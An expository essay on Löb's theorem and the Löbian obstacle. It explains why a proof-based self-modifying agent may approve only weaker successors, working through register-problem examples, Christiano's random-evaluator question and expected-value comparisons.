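# Why an agent that cannot prove its own theorem prover sound may weaken itself, and how it can avoid doing so

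## The problem and the logic behind it

The Löbian obstacle is a problem for self-modifying agents that act only on what they can prove. Self-modifying agents are programs that can rewrite their own code or build other programs to continue their work. An agent of this kind contains a prover, which derives statements from fixed axioms by fixed rules, and the agent takes an action once the prover has derived that the action achieves the agent's goal. The obstacle arises when the action is to build a successor that reasons exactly as the agent does. The natural way to approve the successor is to prove that whatever it proves is true. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, proved a theorem that rules this out for any consistent prover of reasonable strength. Such proofs do exist for successors with suitably weaker provers, so an agent that insists on proof may approve a successor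 weaker than itself and reject one that is equally strong.

A prover that works from the usual axioms of arithmetic can check a proof that 17 is prime line by line and add "17 is prime" to its conclusions. It can do the same with any other correct proof in its system, but it never derives the general claim that whatever it proves is true. This gap hardly matters while the prover stays the same, because each theorem arrives with its proof and the agent can use it immediately. The gap matters once the agent can rewrite itself. The rewritten agent's prover will derive theorems that nobody has derived yet, so the current agent can't check them one by one. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the new prover proves is true, and its own prover can't supply one.

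### Theories, proofs and truth

A theory, T for short, is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which describes the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA has a symbol S for "the next number after", so 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Its axioms include x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). A proof is a finite list of lines in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. For example, to prove that 1 + 1 = 2, we get S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) from the second axiom and S0 + 0 = S0 from the first, and combine them to get S0 + S0 = SS0. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can take mathematicians centuries.

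A theory is sound if all its theorems are true, which for arithmetic means true of the whole numbers. It is consistent if it does not prove a contradiction. Logicians write ⊥ for some fixed contradiction, such as "0 is not equal to 0". Adding the axiom 1 + 1 = 3 to PA makes it inconsistent, since PA already proves that 1 + 1 is not 3. A theory whose only axiom is "there is a largest number" is consistent but unsound. No contradiction follows from the axiom, because it is true of the numbers from 0 to 10, but it is false of the whole numbers.

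Soundness is stronger than consistency. A sound theory proves only true statements, so it never proves a contradiction, but a consistent theory can prove false statements as long as they don't lead to a contradiction. An agent that acts on its theorems needs soundness, because consistent but false beliefs about a bridge's strength can still lead it to send a lorry over a bridge that can't hold it.

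### Writing "T proves φ" inside T

The language of PA can express only statements about numbers, so we must first translate a statement about proofs into one about numbers. Kurt Gödel showed how in 1931. Each symbol gets a code, say 1 for the symbol 0, 2 for S and 3 for the equals sign. The formula 0 = 0 then has the number 131, and a whole proof, written as a sequence of formulas with separators, has a much longer number. "The number m encodes a proof of the formula with number n" is then a relation between two numbers, which a program can check by calculation. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, writes this relation as Bew(m, n) and defines □φ, "φ is provable", as the claim that some number m stands in that relation to the number of φ. □φ is therefore an ordinary arithmetical statement, which T can prove or fail to prove like any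 other.

Löb listed five conditions on this way of expressing provability. He took four from the second volume of Hilbert and Bernays's *Grundlagen der Mathematik* and derived the fifth. His main argument rests on three of them:

- If T proves φ, then T proves □φ. An actual proof has an actual number, and T can carry out the calculation that confirms it.
- T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). Anyone with a proof of an implication and a proof of its first half can join them and add one step.
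- T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first condition again, now as a theorem of T.

Under the first condition, if T proves φ, then T also proves □φ. It does not follow that T proves φ → □φ, which would mean that every true sentence has a proof.

These conditions matter because a formula can pick out exactly the provable statements and still be a poor rendering of "provable". Georg Kreisel showed this in 1953, as Halbach and Visser recount in *The Henkin Sentence* (2014). In a simpler version of his example, suggested by Leon Henkin, the formula reads "x is provable and x is not t", where t is the number of the sentence that applies this formula to t. That sentence ascribes "provability" to itself, and T refutes it because its second clause is "t is not t". If T is consistent, it cannot also prove the sentence, so the extra clause excludes nothing provable. With the standard □, the corresponding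 sentence is a theorem. Henkin, whose question Kreisel was answering, objected that such a formula does not express provability at all.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

With □ in hand, T's consistency becomes a statement of T, namely ¬□⊥, "no proof of a contradiction exists". At the end of his 1931 paper Gödel claimed, and sketched a proof, that no theory can prove this of itself if it is consistent, axiomatizable and sufficiently strong. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives the result in that form under its usual name, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. ("Axiomatizable" means, roughly, that a program could list the axioms.)

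Löb's theorem covers every statement φ, contradictory or not:

**If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.**

By Löb's theorem, T proves "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when T proves φ itself, so the conditional adds nothing. Critch illustrates this oddity with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that bears on the distribution of the primes. If T proved even the modest claim that the hypothesis is true if it is provable, T would also prove the hypothesis itself, without any reasoning about the primes. T would then be unsound if the hypothesis is false.

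The proof needs a sentence L that T can prove equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". This kind of self-reference takes only arithmetic. If formula number k has a blank in it, let s(k) be the number of the sentence produced by writing k into that blank. Computing s is routine, so T can express it. Let f be the number of the formula "if the sentence with number s(_) is provable, then φ". Writing f into the blank gives the sentence "if the sentence with number s(f) is provable, then φ". This sentence is L, and by the definition of s, its number is s(f).

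Each line of what follows is a theorem of T.

1. L ↔ (□L → φ), by the construction of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), from line 1 by the first condition.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), from line 2 by the second condition.
4. □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ), by the second condition again.
5. □L → □□L, by the third condition.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 3, 4 and 5.
7. □φ → φ, the hypothesis of the theorem.
8. □L → φ, from lines 6 and 7.
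9. L, because line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1.
10. □L, from line 9 by the first condition.
11. φ, from lines 8 and 10.

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any φ, true or false. We use the hypothesis only at line 7, and the rest takes a few steps of elementary logic. The argument does not depend on what φ is about.

At his referee's suggestion, Löb added a version in plain English. Let A be any sentence, and consider "If this sentence is true, then so is A." Suppose the sentence is true. Then A follows. We have now shown that if the sentence is true, so is A. But that is the sentence itself, so it is true, and so is A. This reasoning would make every sentence true, which is a paradox. The formal proof follows the same steps with "provable" in place of "true", but by line 6 it has only □φ where the paradox would already have φ. The hypothesis that □φ → φ is provable supplies the missing step.

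Gödel's second theorem, that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency, follows from Löb's theorem when φ is ⊥. The consistency statement ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, because denying a statement means saying that it implies a contradiction. If T proves its own consistency, it therefore proves □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it also proves ⊥, so T is inconsistent.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to T as an axiom. The enlarged theory proves ¬□φ, "T does not prove φ". It can also prove that if T does not prove φ, then adding ¬φ to T creates no contradiction. The enlarged theory therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Adding ¬φ to T creates a contradiction only if T already proves φ, so T proves φ.

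Choosing a different formula for provability helps the agent very little. J. Barkley Rosser's variant counts φ as provable if it has a proof and no proof of its negation has a smaller number. The second incompleteness theorem fails for this formula, as Halbach and Visser note, so a consistent T can prove that ⊥ is unprovable in Rosser's sense. But let P be any formula such that T proves P(φ) whenever T proves φ. If T is consistent, there is still at least one statement of the form "if P(φ), then φ" that it cannot prove. To see why, use the construction that produced L to produce a sentence M that is equivalent to "not P(M)". If T proved P(M) → M, then within T the assumption P(M) would give M, and M gives "not P(M)". T would therefore prove "not P(M)", which is equivalent to M. Having proved M, T would also prove P(M), contradicting its consistency.

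### The soundness schema and T+1

No single sentence of PA's language expresses "everything PA proves is true", because that would require a formula for "true". Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic, and Löb's paradox roughly shows what would go wrong if one did. The usual substitute is the soundness schema for T, the infinite collection of statements □φ → φ, one for each formula φ. By Löb's theorem, a consistent T proves only those members whose φ is already a theorem of T.

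The lack of a truth formula also explains why PA can't use an obvious argument for soundness. The argument is that the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, so every line of every proof is true. PA has the induction principle needed for the last step, but it can't state the claim that the induction is supposed to prove.

For any particular number m, T can prove "if m encodes a proof of φ, then φ". If m does encode such a proof, T can prove φ, and the conditional follows. If it does not, T can verify this by calculation, and the conditional holds trivially. But T cannot in general prove □φ → φ, which covers all the numbers at once. The prover that accepts every proof it meets but never derives the general claim is in the same position.

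Someone who believes that T is sound can add every instance of the schema "if T proves φ, then φ" to T as an axiom. The resulting theory, T+1, therefore proves every instance. If T is sound, the new axioms are true, so T+1 is sound as well. T+1 is also strictly stronger than T, because one of the new axioms is □⊥ → ⊥, which expresses the consistency of T and which T does not prove.

Adding only the axiom "T is consistent" to a sound theory T gives a stronger theory, but one that still does not prove the soundness schema for T. One instance of the schema is "if T proves that T is inconsistent, then T is inconsistent". If the new theory proved this instance, it could use its added axiom to prove that T never proves its own inconsistency. But that is equivalent to the consistency of the new theory, which the new theory cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

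T+1 proves the soundness schema for T but not for itself. Its extra axioms cover only proofs in T, whereas a proof in T+1 may also use those extra axioms, and Löb's theorem applies to T+1 just as it did to T. Adding the soundness schema for T+1 produces T+2, which has the same limitation. A single theory whose axioms include its own soundness schema would make this sequence of extensions unnecessary, and the self-reference trick makes it possible to write one down, but such a theory is inconsistent. It contains □⊥ → ⊥, where □ means provability in that same theory, so by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥.

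### From Henkin's question to self-modifying agents

In 1952 Henkin asked whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable. Löb lectured on his answer at the 1954 International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam and published it the following year. If H is equivalent to □H, then T proves □H → H, and so T proves H. His first version covered only Henkin's sentence, and the referee suggested the general theorem. Paul Christiano applied the theorem to artificial agents in a forum post, *Trusting Yourself (Formally)*, which asked what could stop a self-modifying AI from replacing its deduction engine with one that used fewer resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff's 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, set out a formal model of an agent that must approve its successors. According to *Löb's theorem*, a page on LessWrong,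 the forum where much of this discussion took place, the obstacle was a major focus of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, from perhaps 2011 to 2016, and lost importance there after the invention of the Garrabrant inductor, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

### Unprovable, false and doubted

"T cannot prove its own soundness", "T is unsound" and "the agent doubts T" are different claims that are easy to confuse, and confusing them leads to mistakes.

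PA shows that the first claim doesn't imply the second. PA does not prove its own soundness, yet mathematicians overwhelmingly take it to be sound because of the argument that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth. Löb's theorem holds for every consistent theory with enough arithmetic, however secure, so the missing proof is no evidence against PA in particular. A commenter under *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* said that such a system can't prove that it does prove falsehoods, either. This is right for a sound theory, because the claim would itself be false.

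It is not right for every consistent theory. Halbach and Visser mention, for another purpose, the theory PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". Assume that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem PA does not prove its own consistency, so the enlarged theory is also consistent, although its new axiom is false. Since every proof in PA is also a proof in the enlarged theory, the enlarged theory falsely proves that it is itself inconsistent. A theory's theorems about its own reliability are therefore poor evidence for or against that reliability.

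An agent that cannot prove PA sound does not therefore doubt PA. A person who doubts a bank statement calls the bank, or keeps some money back in case the figure is wrong. An agent that uses PA as its theory takes no such precautions. Whenever its prover derives φ, the agent acts on φ without any discount. It has no opinion of PA, low or otherwise, beyond the particular theorems it has derived.

This agent rejects a successor equal to itself because of its action criterion, the condition it requires before it acts. If that condition is a proof that the successor's conclusions are true, the agent will refuse to build a successor it can prove nothing about, just as it refuses to build one it has shown to be dangerous. An outside engineer may have excellent grounds for thinking the unproven one safe, but those grounds lie in a stronger theory than the agent's own, so the agent can't use them.

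## Testing whether an agent can approve its own successor

We can test whether an agent can approve a given successor by writing out the proof that the agent's action criterion requires and checking whether every line is a theorem of its theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff do this in their 2013 draft for a parent agent that considers building a successor and letting it act alone. Most of the proof follows from the successor's code and simple facts about its surroundings. But one line needs the soundness schema for the successor's theory, and the approval fails at that line if the parent and successor use the same theory.

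Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer the formalism as a model for study, not as a design for a real system. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, ran the test on a related kind of agent. They admitted that it is unrealistic for an agent to reason about its environment in formal logic, but thought this a reasonable place to start because formal logic suits source code much better than the physical world, and a self-improving system will probably use it when it needs to be very sure of some property of its next version. They also expected many features of their analysis to reappear in systems that don't rely on proofs. The Löbian obstacle itself may be an exception, since Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, repeat Stuart Armstrong's observation that it does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically.

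### The register problem

Suppose two registers, memory cells that hold one number each, both start at 0. The goal is to set them to two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12, which are 2 and 6 in either order. A correct pair earns $20, leaving the registers untouched earns nothing, and a wrong pair costs $1,000. The parent agent can't find the answer itself, but is considering a successor with a better search method.

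Guessing is a bad idea because an agent that writes a pair with probability p of being right can expect 20p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars, which is positive only if p is above about 0.98. A proof-based agent writes a pair once it has proved the pair right, without weighing these odds, and otherwise leaves the registers unchanged.

The successor's program has two parts, which Fallenstein and Soares call the suggester and the verifier. The suggester looks for pairs and proofs by any method, however obscure. Only the verifier can write to the registers. It takes a pair and a supposed proof, in the successor's theory T′, that the pair has the right sum and product. It checks the proof line by line and writes the pair only if the proof is valid. The parent doesn't have to trust the suggester or read its code. It only needs to read the verifier, which can be quite short, to establish that the successor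 never writes a pair unless T′ proves that the pair is right.

### Why the criterion must allow the default outcome

Suppose the parent would build the successor only after proving that this achieves the goal. It couldn't prove this even with a flawless verifier, because the successor's search might find nothing. For example, if the required product were 13, no pair of whole numbers would work, since the pairs that sum to 8 have products 0, 7, 12, 15 and 16. A good successor would then leave the registers at 0. A parent that hasn't solved the problem doesn't know whether a solution exists or whether the successor would find it, so it can't prove that the successor will act at all, and it would have to reject even harmless successors.

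The parent's criterion therefore requires a proof that the action leads to G or D. G means that the goal is achieved, and D is the default outcome, which here means that both registers still hold 0. A wrong pair satisfies neither, so the criterion still excludes the 1,000-dollar loss.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, restated the problem from a mathematician's perspective and suggested two ways to handle a search that may fail. The first applies when the parent already knows that some brute-force method will succeed and wants the successor only to look for a faster one. The second redefines the goal so that an exhaustive search that finds nothing is acceptable. Brute force would work for the registers, where there are only nine ordered pairs to try. For harder problems, the second option has the same effect as adding D.

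The successor needs the same looser criterion to build successors of its own, because their searches might fail too. But an agent can satisfy "G or D" by never doing anything, so the criterion alone won't make it useful. For usefulness, Fallenstein and Soares rely on the suggester, which the designer picks in the hope that it will propose something better than the default.

### The parent's proof, line by line

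Build means "the parent builds the successor", Act(a) means "the successor takes action a", and □′φ means "T′ proves φ". For brevity, we assume that the successor acts at most once. The parent reasons in its own theory T and needs to derive Build → (G or D).

1. Build → for every a, if Act(a), then □′(Act(a) → (G or D)).
2. Build → if the successor takes no action, then D.
3. For every a, if □′(Act(a) → (G or D)), then Act(a) → (G or D).
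4. Build → for every a, if Act(a), then G or D. (From lines 1 and 3.)
5. Build → (G or D). (From lines 2 and 4.)

Line 1 is the successor's action criterion, which the parent gets by reading the verifier. Line 2 requires knowing that nothing else in the surroundings will write to the registers. Lines 4 and 5 are elementary logic.

Line 3 takes the parent from "the successor has proved that the act is acceptable" to "the act is acceptable". The code can't establish this. It shows that a valid proof in T′ comes before every write, but whether valid proofs in T′ have true conclusions depends on the axioms of T′. For each action a, line 3 is one instance of the soundness schema for T′, so with finitely many actions the parent needs finitely many instances. (Fallenstein and Soares use a version of the schema with a number variable in it, which covers all the actions in one formula.)

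The same step causes trouble even when the second machine only proves theorems. In Weaver's version, a machine builds an assistant that reasons in the same system and reports when it has proved a sentence A, which would permit the machine to act. The machine learns from the report only that A is provable, and it can't infer A from that. It has to get the proof and check every line, even though it already knows that the proof will pass.

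Weaver points out that the problem with the assistant is easy to repair by letting the machine act on "A is provable" just as it would act on A. Handing over the power to act is harder, because the first machine has to vouch for every judgement the second might make before it receives any reports.

### The same theory and a weaker one

Suppose the parent and successor both use T. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ. The parent could therefore complete line 3 only if it had separately proved that each action the successor might take is acceptable. It would then hardly need the successor's proofs, and in most problems the parent can't prove this because many of the possible actions are bad.

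The pair 3 and 5 has the right sum but the wrong product. The parent tries to prove that the successor won't write it. According to its code, the successor would write the pair only if T proved that 3 × 5 = 12. T also proves that 3 × 5 is not 12, so such a proof would make T inconsistent. To rule it out, the parent must prove that T is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't do this unless T is inconsistent. The parent therefore can't conclude that the successor won't write 3 and 5, even though it can work out that the pair is wrong and see that the successor writes only pairs that T proves right.

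Now suppose the parent reasons in PA+1 and the successor in PA. The instances of the soundness schema for PA are axioms of PA+1, so line 3 needs no further justification. The proof therefore works, and the parent can build the successor. PA+1 also proves that PA is consistent, and therefore that PA never proves 3 × 5 = 12. But the successor, reasoning in PA, can't use the same argument to approve another agent that reasons in PA.

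The approved theory is always weaker than the parent's, as it is in this example. Suppose T is consistent and proves the soundness schema for T′. Whenever T′ proves a statement φ, T can verify the proof, which gives □′φ, and the schema then gives φ. So T proves everything that T′ proves. T also proves that T′ is consistent, which T′ can't prove of itself, so T′ is strictly weaker than T. A parent that requires the whole schema therefore can't approve a successor whose theory is equal to or stronger than its own.

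In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the requirement is that the parent must prove the successor's theory consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves that every action achieves the goal. Consistency is necessary, and for the registers it is also enough, since simple arithmetic refutes any wrong pair and a consistent theory can't prove what it refutes.

For other goals, consistency is not enough. Change the goal to "sooner or later the registers hold a right pair", and give the successor the theory PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". This theory is consistent if PA is. The successor could write 3 and 5 in the registers and start a program that searches for a contradiction in PA and replaces the pair with 2 and 6 when it finds one. Its theory proves that this plan achieves the goal. But the program would search forever, and the registers would keep the wrong pair. A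 parent that relied only on a proof that the successor's theory is consistent would have approved an agent that could fail this way.

There is an easier way to get a safe successor for the original registers. The verifier could ignore proofs, add and multiply the two numbers itself, and write them only if the results are 8 and 12. PA proves, without assuming that PA is sound, that such a verifier never writes a wrong pair. This works because a short calculation settles whether a pair is right. No short calculation settles whether a new bridge design will hold for a century, or whether the successor should build a successor of its own. The registers are a toy version of those cases, so the successor in the example has to rely on proof as well.

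### Comparing an action with a fallback

Fallenstein and Soares's agents judge actions by expected utility (the average value of an action's results, weighted by their probabilities) rather than by whether a goal is achieved or missed. Each agent has a fallback policy for when the suggester offers nothing usable. It takes another action only if it has a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. In the register problem, the fallback is to leave both registers alone, which is worth 0 dollars, and it serves the same role as D above.

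Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, lists what the parent has to prove before it can approve a successor of this kind:

- The successor either follows its own fallback or takes an action that T′ proves to be at least as good.
- The successor's fallback is at least as good as the parent's.
- T′ is sound, in the sense of the schema.
- The parent's action really does install the successor.

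The first item is our line 1, and the parent can again establish it by inspecting the code. The second and fourth concern the design and the environment. Fallenstein and Soares consider the case where both agents use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and the proof fails at the third item. They show that if the third item could be proved, then by Löb's theorem T would have to prove that every action open to the successor is at least as good as its fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy available.

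Soares relaxes the fourth item because a cosmic ray or hardware fault might spoil the installation. The parent may then average the value over failed and successful installations, but it values each successful one only at the value of the successor's fallback. The average must be at least the value of the parent's fallback.

This condition is hard to meet for the registers. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a botched successor writes a wrong pair. That contributes −1 dollar to the average, and the successful cases contribute 0, so the condition fails. A successor that reliably solved the problem when properly installed would earn about 19 dollars on average, but the parent can't assume this because it hasn't proved that the search will succeed. The successor passes only if botched installations do no harm on average or if it has a better fallback than the parent's.

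### Approving a successor without predicting it

The parent's five-line proof doesn't contain the numbers 2 or 6. Each line about the successor's actions covers either all of them at once or the case where there are none. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff require this under what they call the Vingean principle, after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. According to *New report*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the reason is that an agent able to predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make, but they knew how it searched the possible continuations, so they could be confident that it was trying to win.

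The obstacle is easy to avoid if we drop the principle. The parent could run the successor in a simulation, see it choose 2 and 6, and check the sum and the product. It could then prove that building the successor will put a correct pair into the registers, without relying on the soundness of T. But by then the parent has carried out the successor's whole search and could write the answer into the registers itself.

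A simulation also covers only the situation the parent simulates. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, the successor makes a new observation before it acts, and the parent's approval has to hold whatever the successor observes. If the observation consisted of thirty yes-or-no readings, the parent would have more than a billion simulations to run.

The parent could also inspect each of the successor's proofs before the successor acts on it. Once the parent has checked a proof in T, it has the conclusion directly and doesn't need line 3. This can be a sensible way to use an assistant, because checking a proof often takes far less computation than finding it. But Weaver notes that a proof may be astronomically long even when a short argument shows that it exists, and the parent could never finish checking such a proof.

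More importantly, the parent now has to approve each of the successor's acts separately beforehand. It has to keep supervising for as long as the successor works, and it can't approve an act whose justification it can't follow. A program that rewrites itself can't supervise its successor this way, because the old version is gone by the time the new one starts to act. *Embedded Agency* (2019) also describes successors that must decide what to do in situations their builders can't understand, and a builder can hardly approve those decisions one by one in advance.

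An agent faces this problem even if it builds nothing new. *Embedded Agency* treats building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time as essentially the same problem. Arbital's example is a chess program deciding whether to think for another minute. The program would have no reason to continue if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing, yet it can't know those thoughts before it has them. If it demanded a proof that its later conclusions will be true, it would need line 3 with its own theory in place of T′.

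## When weakening becomes the better choice

When an agent can't prove its own theory sound, whether it weakens itself depends on its other options and how it compares them. The lack of a proof isn't enough by itself to make it do so. People can't prove that their memories are reliable either, and they still use them.

The agent again faces the register problem, in which a right pair earns $20, a wrong pair costs $1,000 and untouched registers earn nothing. It also faces a yes-or-no question in arithmetic that can be settled in PA+1 but not in PA. A right answer earns $50, a wrong one costs $1,000 and a blank earns nothing. The agent reasons in PA+1, and its computer will shut down tonight. To run in the morning, it can install a copy of itself, a version that reasons in PA, or nothing. The agent knows that a right pair exists and that either program will search until it has proved some pair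 right, but the agent hasn't solved either problem yet.

| Option | Lowest value the agent can guarantee | Actual value if PA+1 is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Keep PA+1 | −$2,000 | $70 |
| Switch to PA | $20 | $20 |
| Install nothing | $0 | $0 |

The worst outcome in the problem, a wrong pair together with a wrong answer, is −$2,000. The agent can't rule it out, because PA+1 doesn't prove its own consistency and an inconsistent prover could prove anything. PA+1 does prove that PA is sound, so the agent knows that the PA program will write a right pair and will either answer the question correctly or leave it blank. If the agent picks the option with the best guarantee, it switches to PA and gives up $50. The LessWrong post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes the same tendency in the most obvious design for an AI that builds successors, where the proof system seems to get weaker at each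 step.

The PA+1 program is no more dangerous than the PA program. An engineer who reasons in PA+2 could prove that the PA+1 program earns at least as much. The agent prefers the PA program only because it can prove more about that program.

### What has to hold for the agent to weaken itself

The agent in the example weakens itself because it must justify its own continuation as it would any other action, it has a weaker theory available that it can prove sound, and it ranks its options by what it can prove about them. Removing any one of these conditions can remove the incentive, although very harmful errors can have a similar effect on an agent that ranks its options by probabilities.

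Suppose first that the computer stays on and the agent's fallback policy is to keep running in PA+1. Fallenstein and Soares's agents need a proof only to depart from their fallback policy, so this agent may switch to PA only after proving that the PA program is worth at least as much as the PA+1 program. That is false here, since the PA program earns $20 and the PA+1 program earns $70. A sound theory doesn't prove false statements, so the agent stays in PA+1.

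This protects the agent only while it stays exactly as it is. Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving system to modify itself regularly while leaving most of its architecture intact. If the agent wants to replace one slow sorting routine, the new version differs from the fallback, so the agent has to justify all of it, including the unchanged prover. It may then keep the slow routine forever. Making continuation the default can therefore stop the agent from improving itself as well as from weakening itself. When the agent must move to new hardware, as in the original example, no version of it continues by default.

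Suppose the agent has no weaker theory to switch to. It can keep PA+1, with a guarantee of −$2,000, or install nothing, with a guarantee of $0. It installs nothing because that option has the better guarantee. The agent no longer has an incentive to weaken itself, but it shuts down, which the designer did not want.

Strong theories can usually prove some weaker theories sound. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that ZFC can prove the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. ZFC can also prove the soundness schema for any such set F, which says "if F proves φ, then φ" for each formula φ. To see this, add ¬φ to ZFC. The enlarged theory can likewise prove the consistency of any finite set of its axioms, including F together with ¬φ, so it proves that F doesn't prove φ. ZFC therefore proves "if φ is false, then F doesn't prove φ", which is equivalent to "if F proves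 φ, then φ".

ZFC even proves the general statement that every finite set of its axioms has a consistency proof in ZFC. This comes close to proving that ZFC is consistent, since any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms. But completing the proof would require inferring "these axioms are consistent" from "ZFC proves that these axioms are consistent", and that step needs ZFC's own soundness schema. An agent that reasons in ZFC can therefore approve successors that use larger and larger finite parts of its theory, but not one that uses all of it. The part it picks must also be useful. A prover with no axioms of arithmetic is safe, but it would leave the registers at 0 and earn no more than installing nothing.

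Finally, the agent might weigh its options by expected value rather than rank them by guarantees. If it is 99 per cent confident that PA+1 is sound, keeping PA+1 is worth 0.99 × 70 − 0.01 × 2,000, or about $49, even if we charge it the full $2,000 whenever PA+1 is unsound. Switching to PA gets it at most $20, so it keeps PA+1.

### Christiano's random evaluator

Paul Christiano posed the problem with a much worse replacement for the prover. The AI in *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* operates in a fixed environment that it knows completely, so every question it cares about is mathematical. It makes decisions with a deduction engine (a prover, in our terms), which uses energy the AI needs for other purposes. A program that labelled statements true or false pseudo-randomly would use less energy, and Christiano asks why the AI shouldn't switch to it.

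Nobody thinks the switch is a good idea, but the question helps us work out what the AI would have to know to refuse, and whether it could know this. Christiano points out that Löb's theorem is an obstacle to the engine proving its own usefulness.

A commenter thought the answer was straightforward. The AI deduces the result of each choice and takes the best one. It will deduce that the random evaluator would make its later decisions random, which will almost never be the best result, so it will keep the engine. On this view the AI doesn't need to prove its engine consistent, because using the engine to decide is what trusting it means.

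Christiano replied with an example in which the AI has to open one of two boxes. Its engine deduces that box B would kill it and box A contains a nickel, so it opens A. Before this, the AI considers whether to use the engine or save energy by guessing. According to Christiano, the claim that the engine is useful amounts to "if the engine outputs that A is better, then A is better", which is an instance of the soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, an engine that proved this claim would also prove that A is better, whatever the boxes contained.

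To be useful, the engine must also be right when it outputs that B is better, which Christiano's sentence does not cover. If it also proved "if the engine outputs that B is better, then B is better", then by Löb's theorem it would prove both "A is better" and "B is better", and would be inconsistent. A consistent engine can prove at most one of the two conditionals, and only if it can already prove which box is better.

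The commenter wasn't persuaded, and asked beneath Christiano's post why the AI may simply deduce consequences when it chooses between A and B, but must first deduce that its deducer is useful when it chooses between deducing and guessing. The AI seemed to them to be using two decision procedures. The thread leaves the question open, but the AI can use the same procedure for both choices and still have trouble with one of them. It needs facts about the boxes to choose a box, but to decide whether to keep the engine, it needs to know what will happen if the engine chooses later, which depends on whether the engine's later conclusions will be right.

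If the AI already knows what is in the boxes, it can work out the later choice now, and the commenter's method succeeds. The method fails for boxes that will arrive tomorrow with unknown contents, and those are the cases that give the AI a reason to keep an engine.

For such boxes, ranking by guarantees can favour guessing over deducing. Suppose that exactly one of tomorrow's boxes is deadly and that the AI can treat the evaluator's output as a fair coin. It can prove that guessing has a one-in-two chance of killing it. It can't prove that deducing is any safer, or even that deducing isn't certain to kill it, because it can't rule out that the engine will prove the deadly box better. An AI that picked the option with the best guarantee would therefore guess. This counts against ranking by guarantees more than it counts against the engine. It also means that such an AI could choose an unsound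 replacement for its engine if it could prove more about the replacement's value than about the engine's.

Another commenter, who had said that a prover can't prove itself wrong, pointed out that it can prove the random evaluator gives false answers, so the evaluator is "clearly at least as bad". The prover can't prove this sensible judgement, because as far as it can tell, it might itself prove every false statement, whereas the evaluator accepts only about half of them. Christiano agreed with the commenter but replied that correct deductions take energy. If the prover is merely no worse than the evaluator, the AI should choose the one that uses less energy.

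### When the agent really doubts its theory

So far the agent has been unable to prove its theory sound, but has not doubted it. Christiano also asked about an agent that is 99 per cent confident that it is correct. How an agent can hold such a belief about itself without contradiction is a separate problem in probabilistic logic, but we can work out how the belief would affect what it does.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A strong prover is sound with probability 0.99 and worth 100 if it is sound. A weak prover is sound with probability 0.999 and worth 95 if it is sound. Either costs L if it is unsound. Their expected values are:

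- Strong prover: 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × L = 99 − 0.01L
- Weak prover: 0.999 × 95 − 0.001 × L = 94.905 − 0.001L

With L = 1,000, the strong prover is worth 89 and the weak one about 93.9, so the agent weakens itself. With L = 100, they are worth 98 and about 94.8, so it keeps the strong prover. The two provers are worth the same when 0.009L = 4.095, or L = 455.

The switching point is quite sensitive to the other numbers. If the weak prover were worth 99 instead of 95, the agent would weaken itself at any L above 11. The switching point would rise to about 5,455 if both provers were ten times less likely to be unsound, or if only one unsound prover in ten did any harm and the others worked as well as sound ones. The second assumption may be more realistic, because a theory can have false theorems that never affect what the agent does.

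If the strong theory proves everything the weak one does, the weak theory is sound whenever the strong one is. The 0.009 is then the probability that the weak theory is sound but something the strong theory adds is false. Weakening itself makes the agent safer only to the extent that it doubts those additions.

PA+1 is sound if and only if PA is, so an agent that accepts this equivalence must give both the same probability of being sound. If PA+1 is worth 100 when sound, PA is worth 95 when sound, and each is sound with probability 0.99, then PA+1 is ahead by 4.95 however large L is. Real doubt about soundness therefore gives the agent no reason to move from PA+1 to PA, although the proof requirement encouraged that move in the register example. Doubt can justify dropping a new and disputed axiom, such as one asserting that some enormous infinite set exists.

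The doubting agent weakens itself only when an error would cost more than 455, whereas an agent that ranks by guarantees may do so over a penalty of a few dollars. A century of use without a false result might also change the doubting agent's choice by raising the 0.99, but it wouldn't change what PA+1 can prove about itself.

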